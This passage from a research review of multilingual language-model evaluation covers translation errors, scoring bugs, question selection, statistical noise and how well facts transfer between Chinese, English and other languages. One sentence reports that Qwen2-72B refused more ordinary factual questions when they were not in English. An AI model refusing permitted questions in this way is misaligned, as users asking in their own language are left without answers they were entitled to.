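As in the two-by-two test, translation losses in either direction enlarge the home-language effect and therefore the KnowledgeGap. Translation losses would have to average 0.46 units across the two directions to account for the whole Chinese KnowledgeGap of 0.92. That is a loss of about 11 percentage points for questions near 50% accuracy.

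A loss that large is unlikely for the local questions, because native speakers rated only 2.4% of the Chinese items as poor and then removed the flawed translations. But even a faithful translation can be harder than the original, because many Chinese names with different characters have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, and spellings vary by dialect. In another dataset, one English question is which Cantonese opera singer trained Wu Qianfeng, and the expected answer is Chan Fei Nong. The pupil's name follows Mandarin pronunciation, while the teacher's surname follows Cantonese. A model could answer this question correctly in Chinese but get it wrong in English because it fails to match the spellings to the right people.

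Zhang and colleagues did not run the same check on the general questions, where the risk may be greater. Yeom and colleagues audited a small sample from MMMLU, a professional translation of the same exam. They found major defects in 2 of 24 English questions and in up to 10 of 24 in Chinese and in Hindi. Most were mistranslated or corrupted answer options, such as fractions turned into dates. Defects at that rate in Global-MMLU could account for much of the Chinese GlobalGap.

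The LocalGap is safer evidence because it does not depend on the general questions. Chinese-made models had a LocalGap of +1.07, equivalent to a rise from 50% in English to about 74% in Chinese. Other models answered the same English translations and had a LocalGap of only +0.28, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. Memorisation might explain it, as on the Chinese medical exams. The Chinese questions come from CMMLU, a public exam collection, and a model trained on more Chinese web text is more likely to have seen them with their answers.

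### Everyday questions and the neurons behind the answers

Models also do better in Chinese on questions other than exam questions. Ying and colleagues found that models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about everyday matters in China, such as food, sport and school. These questions are less likely than exam papers to appear online with an answer key. The advantage was larger for Indonesian, at 15.7 points, but models scored about one point lower in Persian than in English. Ying and colleagues attribute the Persian result to models such as Bloomz-7B, which had little or no Persian in its training data.

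Even models that were clearly better in English on general tests, such as Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions about China better in Chinese. On a translated MMLU, for example, Llama-3-8B scored 64.4% in English and 54.5% in Chinese, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% in English and 60.8% in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues looked for an explanation in the two models' neurons, the small units in each layer that take a high or low value as the model processes text. They asked each question in English and in Chinese, and recorded the five most active neurons in every layer while the model wrote its answer. They then calculated what share of the neurons recorded for the Chinese answer were not recorded for the English one, and compared this share between questions about the United States and questions about China.

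In Llama-3-8B, the share of language-specific neurons was higher for local questions in Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean, the languages in which the model did better on local questions than in English. The share was lower in Sundanese, where the model had no such advantage. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with higher shares in Chinese and Korean and lower shares in Persian and Sundanese. Spanish was an exception, which Ying and colleagues attributed to its similarity to English.

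These results are consistent with a model using knowledge in Chinese that it does not access in English. But they are correlations, and differences in the wording of the answers could explain them more simply. An answer about China may contain a Chinese name or dish that is written quite differently in English, while an answer about the United States may be a number or a brand name that looks the same in both languages. The active neurons would then differ because the words differ, even if the model retrieved the fact in the same way.

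Switching neurons off is a better test of what they do. Ying and colleagues did this only to decide how many neurons to count, and they used English questions about the United States. Accuracy fell sharply on those questions but changed little on a separate science test, so the selected neurons seem to matter for the answers. They did not switch off the Chinese-specific neurons to see whether accuracy fell more on questions about China than on other questions in Chinese.

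### Facts with no English page

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* introduced the KoLasSimpleQA dataset, which sorts facts by how widely they are known. Its questions come from Wikipedia in nine languages, including Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. Local questions are based on articles that exist in only one language, and general questions on articles available in the most languages. GPT-4o wrote the questions in each language and translated them into English, and native speakers checked the originals.

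Translating general questions into English improved scores for most of the 12 models in most languages. On local questions, models generally did better in the original language. The result on general questions reduces the doubt about *The Masked Advantage*, because here the English version was the translation, so translation errors could only have lowered the English scores. An English advantage on general facts is therefore probably not just a product of bad translations into other languages.

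The local questions are an extreme case. If a subject has no English Wikipedia article, a model has probably seen very little about it in English, so an advantage for the local language is much less surprising than it would be on questions about famous Chinese cities or emperors.

Asking in the right language doesn't help when a model lacks the fact. On general questions in Chinese, GPT-4o scored 95.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.9, on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with accuracy on those the model attempted. On local Chinese questions, also asked in Chinese, GPT-4o fell to 24.0 and DeepSeek-R1 to 52.4. DeepSeek-R1 had no such lead on local Korean questions, where it scored 25.3 and GPT-4o scored 38.4. Its strength on Chinese facts seems to come from what it learned about China rather than from a general ability to recall obscure facts.

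### The language of the question and the language of the answer

A model asked a question in Chinese normally answers in Chinese, so most studies change the question language and the answer language together. Yeom and colleagues varied them separately. One of their datasets, LSQA, has 160 questions on the history, geography, society and celebrities associated with each of six languages: English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The models they tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

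| Question language and requested answer language | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Both match the content | 60.8 |
| Only the answer matches | 55.4 |
| Only the question matches | 54.9 |
| Neither matches, but both are the same language | 51.4 |
| Neither matches, and the two differ | 48.5 |

Asking the question in the local language helps about as much as requesting the answer in it, and doing both helps most. Requesting an answer in the local language helps even when the question is in another language, so the benefit does not come only from reading local names in their original form. The figures for answers are based on the language the researchers requested, but an automatic check found that only 74% of the answers were in that language.

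The averages in the table mix this benefit with general skill in each language. Before correcting for that skill, matching the question and answer languages to the content raised accuracy by 27 points on the English content and had no clear effect on the Korean and Hindi content. But the Korean and Hindi comparisons include answers in English, and models are stronger in English on everything. Yeom and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that gives each pair of question and answer languages its own baseline. In that analysis, matching both languages raised accuracy by 19 points for Hindi, 17 for Korean, 10 for Chinese, 9 for Japanese and 5 for French, but lowered it by 5 points for English.

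This is the same masking that Zhang and colleagues found, in a study with free-text answers, newly written questions and a different statistical method. Korean and Hindi at first appear to give no advantage but turn out to give the largest. The English result also suggests that small models do well on English content in English because they are good at English generally, so the dominant-language account holds up in that respect.

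### Studies in which the local language gives no advantage

Other large datasets give different results. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models recall news events from 2015 to 2025. The events came from Wikipedia's yearly lists for 22 countries. DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions in English from the news reports cited in those lists, then translated them for the 16 countries where English is not the main language.

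In 10 of the 16 countries, average accuracy differed by less than 3% between English and the local language. Scores were much lower in Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea) and Amharic (Ethiopia). Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that did better in the local languages on average, and only slightly. Qwen2-72B had the largest drop, mainly because it refused to answer more often when the question was not in English, so the drop overstates its loss of knowledge.

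*TiEBe* is evidence against a large home-language effect in raw scores, at least for events that reach the news. It is weaker evidence against an effect masked by poorer general skill in the local language. If a model is worse at Turkish than at English in general, equal scores on questions about Turkey could mean that better access to Turkish facts makes up for the weaker Turkish. Almeida and colleagues did not translate their general world-events questions, so their data cannot settle this. A weakness of the masking hypothesis is that it is compatible with a tie, a win for the local language and even a modest loss. Only a test that also measures general skill in each language can show that the home-language advantage is absent.

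A clearer conflict comes from *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), which found that models did not answer questions about a country best in that country's own language. The dataset has 49,280 multiple-choice questions in seven languages about nine countries. The questions ask when leaders were born, when wars began, and where national parks and UNESCO World Heritage sites are. Models generally did best in English, followed by German, Spanish and Russian, and did worse in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese.

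The gaps were often large. Averaged over all nine countries, GPT-4 scored 96% on the heritage-site questions in English and 81% in Chinese. Llama-3-8B scored 80% on leaders' birth years in English but 29% in Chinese, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of the scores, however, measure something other than knowledge. Llama-2-7B got 3.8% of the heritage-site questions right in Hindi, far below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Llama-3-8B scored 59% on these questions in English and 89% in German, a gap that is also unlikely to reflect what it knows. Most of the models in the main comparison are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, kept only models that scored above 35% on every question set, which removes the cases where weak language skill hides other effects.

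### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement follows the language in which the researchers first wrote their questions.

| Study | Source of the local questions | First written in | Better query language for local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Local exams and similar sources | Local language | Local for Chinese and French; even or English for most others |
| Ying and colleagues | Everyday life, from shared templates | Local language | Local for Chinese and Indonesian; about even for Persian |
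| KoLasSimpleQA | Wikipedia articles in one language only | Local language | Generally local |
| Yeom and colleagues | New questions by Claude Opus 4.7 | Local language and English | Local for all but English content, after correcting for language skill |
| Almeida and colleagues | News events in Wikipedia's yearly lists | English | About even in 10 of 16 countries |
| Tanwar and colleagues | English Wikipedia lists | English | English and other Western languages |

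Translation errors are one possible reason, since they can only hurt the translated version, which is the English one in the first three studies and the local one in the last two. LSQA avoids most of this problem because Claude wrote each question in both the local language and English from the start. It still shows a 10-point gain for Chinese, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

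The choice of facts probably matters more. A list on English Wikipedia contains facts that people have already written down in English, often many times, such as the location of a World Heritage site in China. A model needs little Chinese to find such a fact, so its general skill in each language decides the result, as the dominant-language account predicts. Local exams and single-language Wikipedia articles contain more facts that rarely appear in English, so the local language can win on questions drawn from them even when the model is weaker in that language.

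Questions about a particular place are therefore too varied for one answer. The number of languages in which a Wikipedia article exists roughly measures how widely people have written about its subject. KoLasSimpleQA uses only the two ends of that scale, which leaves out most of what people are likely to ask about China. A test with questions spread along the whole scale would show how well known a Chinese fact has to be before a model answers questions about it as well in English as in Chinese.

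## How much of the drop comes from translation, scoring or chance?

On one widely used mathematics test, nearly all of the drop comes from errors in the questions and scoring, at least for the strongest models. GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2 after researchers corrected the questions and the scoring program. Harder tests with carefully checked translations still show gaps, including some between English and Chinese, so measurement errors don't explain every drop.

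A model may score lower in one language because a translated question means something different from the original, or because a scoring program fails to read a correct answer. Researchers may also have chosen questions because models fail them, or used different questions for each language. Chance can produce a gap when a test is short or a model's answers vary between attempts.

### Mistranslated questions

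The mathematics test, MGSM, has 250 English grade-school problems that professional translators put into ten other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on it, and every model scored lower in every other language than in English. Some of the results made little sense. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.4% in Swahili but only 82.4% in French, which has far more text online.

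Mistranslation caused some of the drop. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of that price. The German version discounts every glass after the first. Four glasses therefore cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that solves the German version correctly is marked wrong. Another problem asks how many girls are not in the scouts, and the German version leaves out the "not".

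To find such errors, Peter and colleagues picked out the translated questions that most of the strong models missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated each one and checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. The team then retested the models on it, and if they still failed, repeated the process or, where the English was ambiguous, reworded the original. The team changed 22 of the 250 English questions.

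### Correct answers that the scoring program misreads

The team's first scoring program, from the data-science site Kaggle, reads a full stop as a decimal point, so it reads the French answer "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. A more flexible program raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%, and the corrected questions raised it to 98.4%. The worst case was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model that often wrote Bengali answers in Bengali numerals. The more flexible program alone raised its Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

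In Chinese, the new program made no difference to any model, so the whole improvement came from the corrected questions. The table gives each model's English score minus its score in the other language, in points.

| Model | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | French, before | French, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 10.4 | −0.4 |
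| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8 | 4.8 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.8 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 4.0 |

After the corrections, both DeepSeek models are less than a point better at mathematics in English than in Chinese, down from about four points. The uncorrected gap would have counted as evidence that English is their dominant language. The two Gemma models still do clearly worse in Chinese.

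The corrected gaps may be too small, however. Peter and colleagues reworked questions until models could solve them, so questions that models had missed because of weak Chinese may also have become easier. Scores near 100% also leave almost no room for a gap, and the team acknowledges that harder tests might still show one.

Scoring faults can also create false differences between groups of models. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, an audit of Chinese tests, a bug printed the letter of each answer option twice, and American and Chinese-made models seemed to respond differently to more natural Chinese. The difference disappeared when the team fixed the bug and excluded GLM-4.5, a Chinese-made model that gave a readable answer to only 34% of the questions.

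### The cost of translation errors in other tests

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much translation errors lower accuracy, without correcting any questions. They took machine translations of three English tests into 20 European languages, had GPT-5.2 and other models mark the errors, and compared the marks with eight models' answers. Models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer a question correctly if its translation contained an error, after allowing for whether the same model had solved the English original.

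GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of the translated cases, and an error was associated with a score about 6.8 points lower. If the errors caused that difference, they would lower the average score by about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points. This may overstate their effect, because an awkward sentence can be hard both to translate and to understand. Removing the estimated effect of the errors barely changed the ranking of the models. A translated test can therefore show which model is better in French while exaggerating how much each one's score drops.

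Translation errors lower scores much more in tasks where a model has to search the web and use other tools to find an exact answer. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists correct machine translations of such tasks in five languages, not including Chinese. The corrections raised the scores of three leading models by 10.9 to 32.7 points. In one task, the translation program had turned the expected answer, CUB (the Olympic code for Cuba), into the Arabic for "lion cub".

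Large gaps remained in some languages. GPT-5.4 rose from 33.3% to 62.4% in Korean, close to its 66.7% in English, but Claude Opus 4.6 was still about 21 points behind its English score. The linguists also adapted some tasks to local settings, for example by replacing American highways with Korean ones, so the corrected tasks do not exactly match the English ones. Kim and colleagues work for LILT, a translation company with a commercial interest in showing that human correction matters.

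Translation can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes cases in which a word's grammatical gender gives away the correct option because the question and the options were translated separately. Chinese nouns have no grammatical gender, so this problem should not affect Chinese tests.

### Gaps that survive careful translation

Puzzles built from a few fixed sentences avoid most translation errors, because native speakers can check every sentence. For *XLGoBench*, Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026) made five kinds of puzzle, such as ranking players from their match results. They gave four models about 140,000 puzzles in seven languages, and a program compared each answer with the known solution. As a further check, they translated some of the sentences back into English and found no significant change in scores.

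In every language, the models got nearly all the easiest puzzles right and nearly all the hardest ones wrong. Accuracy differed between languages only on puzzles of medium difficulty. This suggests that MGSM shows so little difference between languages partly because it has become too easy for the leading models.

The study compared English and Chinese 20 times, once for each combination of model and puzzle type, and found a significant gap in 7. Six of the seven favoured English, all in Google's two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 25 points lower in Chinese on puzzles about ranking players. In the seventh, the Chinese-made GLM-5.1 scored 25 points higher in Chinese on puzzles about finding the shortest chain of friends between two people.

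These puzzles need no cultural knowledge, so the results are fairly good evidence that some models have a dominant language. The evidence is weaker for GLM-5.1, which showed no significant gap between Chinese and English on the other four puzzle types. Each figure is the largest gap at any difficulty level, so the average gap is smaller.

### Translated and native tests in Chinese

The audit of Chinese tests also checked whether translated questions keep traces of English wording, which could help models that know English best. The team took 228 Chinese questions from MMMLU, a translation of the MMLU exam, and 100 from a reading test called Belebele. A DeepSeek model translated them back into English. Three OpenAI models then answered both the original English questions and the back-translated versions.

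After dropping 28 questions whose back-translation differed too much from the original, the team found losses of 0 to 4.7 points. Five of the six margins of error included zero. The average loss was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Weak Chinese cannot explain this loss, since the models read only English. Two rounds of translation therefore seem to lower these models' scores by a few points at most, although the filter had already removed the worst translations, including those of two questions whose Chinese and English versions were about entirely different things.

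The team also compared scores on MMMLU with scores on INCLUDE, a native benchmark of 545 questions from regional exams in China.

| Model | Native Chinese test (%) | Translated Chinese test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| qwen-max | 85.1 | 72.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 78.4 |

DeepSeek and Qwen scored about 8 and 12 points higher on the native test than on the translated one, more than chance would explain, while GPT-4o scored the same on both. The two tests have no questions in common, so the gaps don't necessarily mean that translated tests understate how good these two models are in Chinese. DeepSeek and Qwen may know more of what Chinese regional exams cover, or may have seen those exams in training.

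A better test changes only the wording of the questions. The team had a DeepSeek model rewrite 120 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese. Excluding GLM-4.5, scores rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance. The rise was about the same for American and Chinese-made models, which is some evidence that unnatural Chinese doesn't lower DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores more than those of American models.

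The gain was much larger, at 10.3 points, on questions that all the OpenAI models had answered correctly in English but at least one had missed in Chinese. Part of that gain probably comes from how the questions were selected, because a model's score on questions it has just missed tends to rise on the next attempt, whatever researchers change.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Selection has a much larger effect in Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls*, who report that most models lose more than 50 points outside English. Their method starts with English questions from existing tests and translates them. It then adds distracting sentences that hint at a wrong answer, in both languages, and searches for the versions that produce the widest gap. Five models answer each pair of questions, and the pair gets a score:

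Score = (share correct in English)² − share correct in the other language

A pair enters the dataset if its score exceeds 0.8. If only four of the five models are right in English, the score can be at most 0.8² = 0.64. A pair therefore qualifies only if all five models are right in English and all five are wrong in the other language. Because pairs are selected for a large drop, the drop in this dataset doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose on an average question.

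On the 342 Chinese pairs, accuracy fell by nearly 60 points on average across ten models. GPT-4o, which was not one of the five models used to select the pairs, lost about 30 points. When Xu and colleagues added it to that group and searched again, its loss rose to 58. Translation without the distracting sentences produced no qualifying pairs in Chinese, Japanese, French or German.

GPT-4o's first result suggests that different models share some weaknesses in Chinese, and the method is useful for finding them. However, a search for failures also tends to pick up mistranslations. Reviewers judged 95 of 100 sampled Chinese pairs equivalent in meaning, but the reviewers were computer science students using translation tools.

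### How large a gap can chance produce?

A test contains only a small sample of the questions it could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the size of this variation, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 80% of 250 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about ±5 points. The Chinese logic test from *P-MMEVAL* has only 80 questions, so its margin at the same accuracy would be nearly ±9 points.

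Suppose the model scores 80% in English and 74% in Chinese. If the scores came from separate sets of 250 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±7 points, so a 6-point gap could easily be chance. When both scores come from the same questions, a paired test can detect smaller differences by using the number of questions the model gets right in only one language.

| Invented example | Right in Chinese | Wrong in Chinese |
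|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 180 | 20 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 45 |

With b = 20 questions right only in English and c = 5 right only in Chinese, the standard error of the difference is:

√([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n) = √([0.1 − 0.0036] / 250) ≈ 0.020

The margin is now just under ±4 points, so the 6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Pairing helps because a very hard question lowers both scores without changing the difference between them.

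Translating a test into more languages reduces sampling error less than writing new questions does. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each, and a problem that is hard in one language is usually hard in the others. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.62 points for one set of MGSM results. Treating every translation as an independent question would have given 0.86.

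Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same test, this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On a programming test with 164 questions, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant, or 8 points if their results are paired question by question. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The same methods work for comparing one model's results in two languages.

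### When answers vary more in one language

Asking a model the same question many times and averaging the scores gives a more precise estimate of the gap between languages, while taking its most common answer can shrink the gap. Suppose a model gives the right year for an event in 90% of its attempts in Hindi and 60% in Hebrew, and its wrong answers are scattered over many years. The average gap is 30 points however often researchers ask. If they instead take the most common of ten answers, it will almost always be right in both languages, and the gap nearly disappears. In this case the model can recall the fact in Hebrew, but less reliably than in Hindi. If it could not recall the fact at all, its most common answer would usually be wrong however often researchers asked.

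Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used this idea to test five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. One of their datasets asks about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. They collected ten answers to each question and found that the more answers they combined within each language, the more alike the combined answers were across languages.

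One question was when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 1991.7, close to the correct year, 1992, but typically varied by about eight years. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of zero, the model answered 1986 every time. Lowering the temperature can therefore replace varied answers with a consistent mistake, and Miller advises against doing so to reduce noise.

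Piratla and colleagues estimate that variance rather than missing knowledge accounts for the drop on about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and 95% of the questions in a second, multiple-choice test. Some of the remaining cases were translation errors. The Chinese version of one question, for example, called the Rock Basement festival "Rock Cellar".

The 90% figure is a share of all the questions, including those that showed no gap. GPT-5 scored 64.6% in the original languages and 58.6% in the others, a gap of only 6 points, so the other 10% of questions could account for all of it. Questions whose answer is a year, about 18% of the dataset, provide stronger evidence. When the team combined ten answers, the gap on these questions was no longer significant for three of four models, though a small gap could go unnoticed in so few questions.

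A gap that comes from variance still hurts users, because most people ask a question once and will get more wrong answers in the language where the model is less consistent.

### Checks for any reported gap

- Both scores should come from the same questions. If they don't, the difference is not a language gap.
- Someone who reads both languages well should have compared the translations with the originals, especially for questions that most models miss in only one language.
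- A score below the level of guessing, or an odd ranking such as French far below Swahili, suggests that the scoring program is misreading answers.
- If researchers kept questions because models failed them, the gap does not apply to ordinary questions.
- Scores close to 100% in both languages leave too little room for a gap to appear.
- With 250 questions, a gap of less than about 7 points needs a paired test before it means much, and preferably several answers to each question.

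## Does a fact learned in one language reach another, and equally in both directions?

Language models often fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another. When researchers asked about facts documented in only one language, the best models of early 2025 could repeat about two-thirds of their correct answers in other languages. Transfer is easier between languages that share a script, which Chinese and English do not. There is less evidence on whether transfer is equal in both directions, because most studies test only one direction or use different facts for each. The one study that taught models the same facts in several languages found that transfer was often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English.

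The rival account holds only if facts learned in one language do not fully transfer to another. If every fact a model learned in Chinese were equally available in English, the language of a question would affect accuracy only because the model is more skilled in some languages than others, and asking about China in Chinese would give no extra advantage.

### Ruling out facts the model never learned

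A wrong answer in Chinese may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact in English and can't use it in Chinese. A right answer is ambiguous too, since the model may have been trained on the fact in both languages. Researchers therefore look for facts that they know the model was trained on in only one language.

| Design | Why the model should know the fact in one language only | Main weakness |
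|---|---|---|
| Facts with a Wikipedia article in one language | Other languages probably have little text on the subject | Other websites may cover it |
| Events after the training cutoff | The model's training data ended before the event, so researchers can teach it in one language | A short burst of extra training may store facts differently from pretraining |
| Invented facts | No text about them exists until researchers write it | As above, and the facts are artificially simple |
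| Facts removed from training text | Researchers delete them from one language's text before training on it | Training is expensive, so the models are small, and traces of a fact can remain |

Researchers usually teach invented facts to finished models, although some have mixed them into pretraining from scratch.

### Facts with a Wikipedia article in one language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, which include Chinese, English, Japanese and Hindi. For example, Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, had an article in German but in none of the other eleven languages. Gemini wrote a question from each article and translated it into the other eleven languages, and people checked the questions and translations. The final set has 384 questions, each in all twelve languages.

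The study calls the language of the article the source language and the language of the question the target language. It reports two scores:

Overall success = questions right in both source and target / all questions

Transfer score = questions right in both source and target / questions right in source

Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model in the paper, this is 41.6 / 65.0, or 64%. The same calculation separates the facts each model apparently lacks from those it fails to transfer and those it can use in both languages.

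| Model | Wrong in source (%) | Right in source, wrong in target (%) | Right in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36 | 22 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78 | 13 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 | 9 | 3 |

Missing knowledge is a larger problem than failed transfer for all four models, and by far for the two small ones. Qwen2.5 7B fails to transfer three-quarters of the facts it has learned, but it has learned so few of the tested facts that better transfer would barely raise its overall score. Gemini 2.5 Pro later raised the best overall success to 52.6%, according to Google Research's *ECLeKTic* page, which doesn't include a new transfer score.

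A transfer score below 100% doesn't always mean that a model can recall some facts in only one language. If a model recalls a fact correctly on 80% of attempts in each of two languages, its expected transfer score is 80%, even though language makes no difference. Piratla and colleagues found that much of the apparent gap on questions of this kind comes from variation between attempts. Goldman and colleagues did not measure how often a model repeats its own correct answer in the source language, so the loss caused by language is probably smaller than 35%.

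They did test where the process fails, by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively more help.

| Help given with the question | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3 |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4 |
| The name of the source language | 70.0 |
| The source language and the article's title in that language | 75.8 |
| The relevant passage in the source language | 96.0 |

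When given the passage, the model could nearly always read it in one language and answer in another. The difficulty is therefore mostly in recalling the fact. The model can recall some facts that seem unavailable when given a better cue, such as the article's title, which often gives a name in its original spelling.

Hupkes and Bogoychev used a slightly different measure for *MultiLoKo*, the dataset of locally written questions in 31 languages. They took the questions a model answered correctly in English or the local language, and calculated the share it answered correctly in both. That share was 46% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, 45% for GPT-4o and 40% for the base version of Qwen2.5 72B.

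These figures are much lower than Gemini's 65% in *ECLeKTic* partly because the denominators differ. If a model scores the same in both languages, a 46% overlap means that 63% of its correct answers in one language are also correct in the other, so the two datasets roughly agree. *MultiLoKo* is weaker evidence about transfer because its topics can also have English Wikipedia articles. Hupkes and Bogoychev point out that a model with a small home advantage may have seen more of the local facts in English.

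The comparison of languages shows both kinds of failure. The Bengali questions ranked 26th among the languages by average score when models answered in Bengali, but 4th when they answered in English, so models seem to know many of the facts but handle Bengali badly. The Russian questions fell from 7th in Russian to 21st in English, as one would expect if models learned many of those facts in Russian and could not use them in English.

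### Is the barrier the language or the script?

In *ECLeKTic*, facts moved most easily between languages that share a script. Indonesian is unrelated to German or Spanish, yet it exchanged facts with them about as well as they did with each other, and all three use the Latin alphabet. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese, to 100%, from German to Indonesian. (The perfect score rests on at most 16 questions.)

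Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested whether script matters once other differences are taken into account. They gave both datasets to five open reasoning models, including two Qwen3 models and the Chinese-made GLM-4.5-Air, and fitted a regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each factor:

P(correct) = constant + a × reading score + b × same script + c × same language family + d × same language + model + source language

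"Same script" is 1 if the question's language and the fact's source language share a script, and 0 otherwise. The reading score is the model's accuracy in the question's language on Belebele, a test that supplies the passage, so it requires no outside knowledge. The last two terms account for some models being better and some sets of questions being harder.

Asking in a language that shared a script with the fact's source language raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on *ECLeKTic* and 13.3 on *MultiLoKo*. Asking in a language from the same family, or even in the source language itself, made no further significant difference. After adjusting for the model's reading skill in each language, a fact learned in French was about as available in Spanish as in French.

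The result is less informative about Chinese. In *MultiLoKo*, a question about a Chinese fact comes in either Chinese or English, so the script and the language always change together. *ECLeKTic* adds Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, but most of its languages that don't use the Latin alphabet have their own script. Almost all the evidence that language doesn't matter beyond script therefore comes from languages written in the Latin alphabet. For Chinese and English, the 13-point loss could come from the script, the language or both.

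One likely reason for the loss is that a model may fail to match a name's Latin spelling with the Chinese characters in which it learned the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by starting the model's reasoning with text that gave the key name in the question's source language. A control used the same text without the name.

| Model | Different script, without name (%) | Different script, with name (%) | Same script, without name (%) | Same script, with name (%) |
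|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

Supplying the original name raised accuracy by about 2 points when the scripts differed and by half a point when they matched. Across the three models, this closed about a quarter of the raw difference between the two kinds of question. Some of that gain may come from correcting a flaw in the test. If a translator has spelled an obscure name in an unfamiliar way, the original also removes an ambiguity that might confuse a human reader.

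The team then tried to teach two models to work out the original name themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 387 examples and GPT-OSS-120B on 599. The reasoning in each example starts by considering what the name in the question might have been before translation. In one, the model infers that "Dzeelda" in a Hungarian question probably means the video game Zelda. The team only quickly checked some of the answers in the examples, because they wanted to teach this habit rather than facts.

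After fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B's score on *ECLeKTic* rose from 18.1% to 18.9%. The gain was slightly larger in languages not written in the Latin alphabet, from 15.1% to 16.3%. These gains are small, but the fine-tuning was not meant to add facts, so the model presumably made better use of facts it had already learned.

### Teaching a model about new events

When a test uses facts from Wikipedia, researchers can't be sure which of them a model read in training. In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) removed most of this doubt by using films, songs and sports matches from January to August 2025, at least six months after the models' training cutoffs. They also asked each model to briefly summarise every item and discarded the items it recognised.

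They then continued training each model on documents about these items in one language and tested it with multiple-choice questions in the others. A question might ask for the final score of a baseball game. GPT-4o-mini translated the documents and questions so the team could teach the same facts in English, Japanese, Chinese, French or Spanish, which gives 20 directions of transfer.

| Model | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) |
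|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 74.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 30.4 | 66.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.9 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 65.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.1 | 56.7 |

These are averages over all directions and all three subjects. They are much higher than the same small models' scores on *ECLeKTic*, partly because the questions have four options, so a model that guesses in the target language is right a quarter of the time. Transfer was weakest for sports, where questions are about details such as exact scores.

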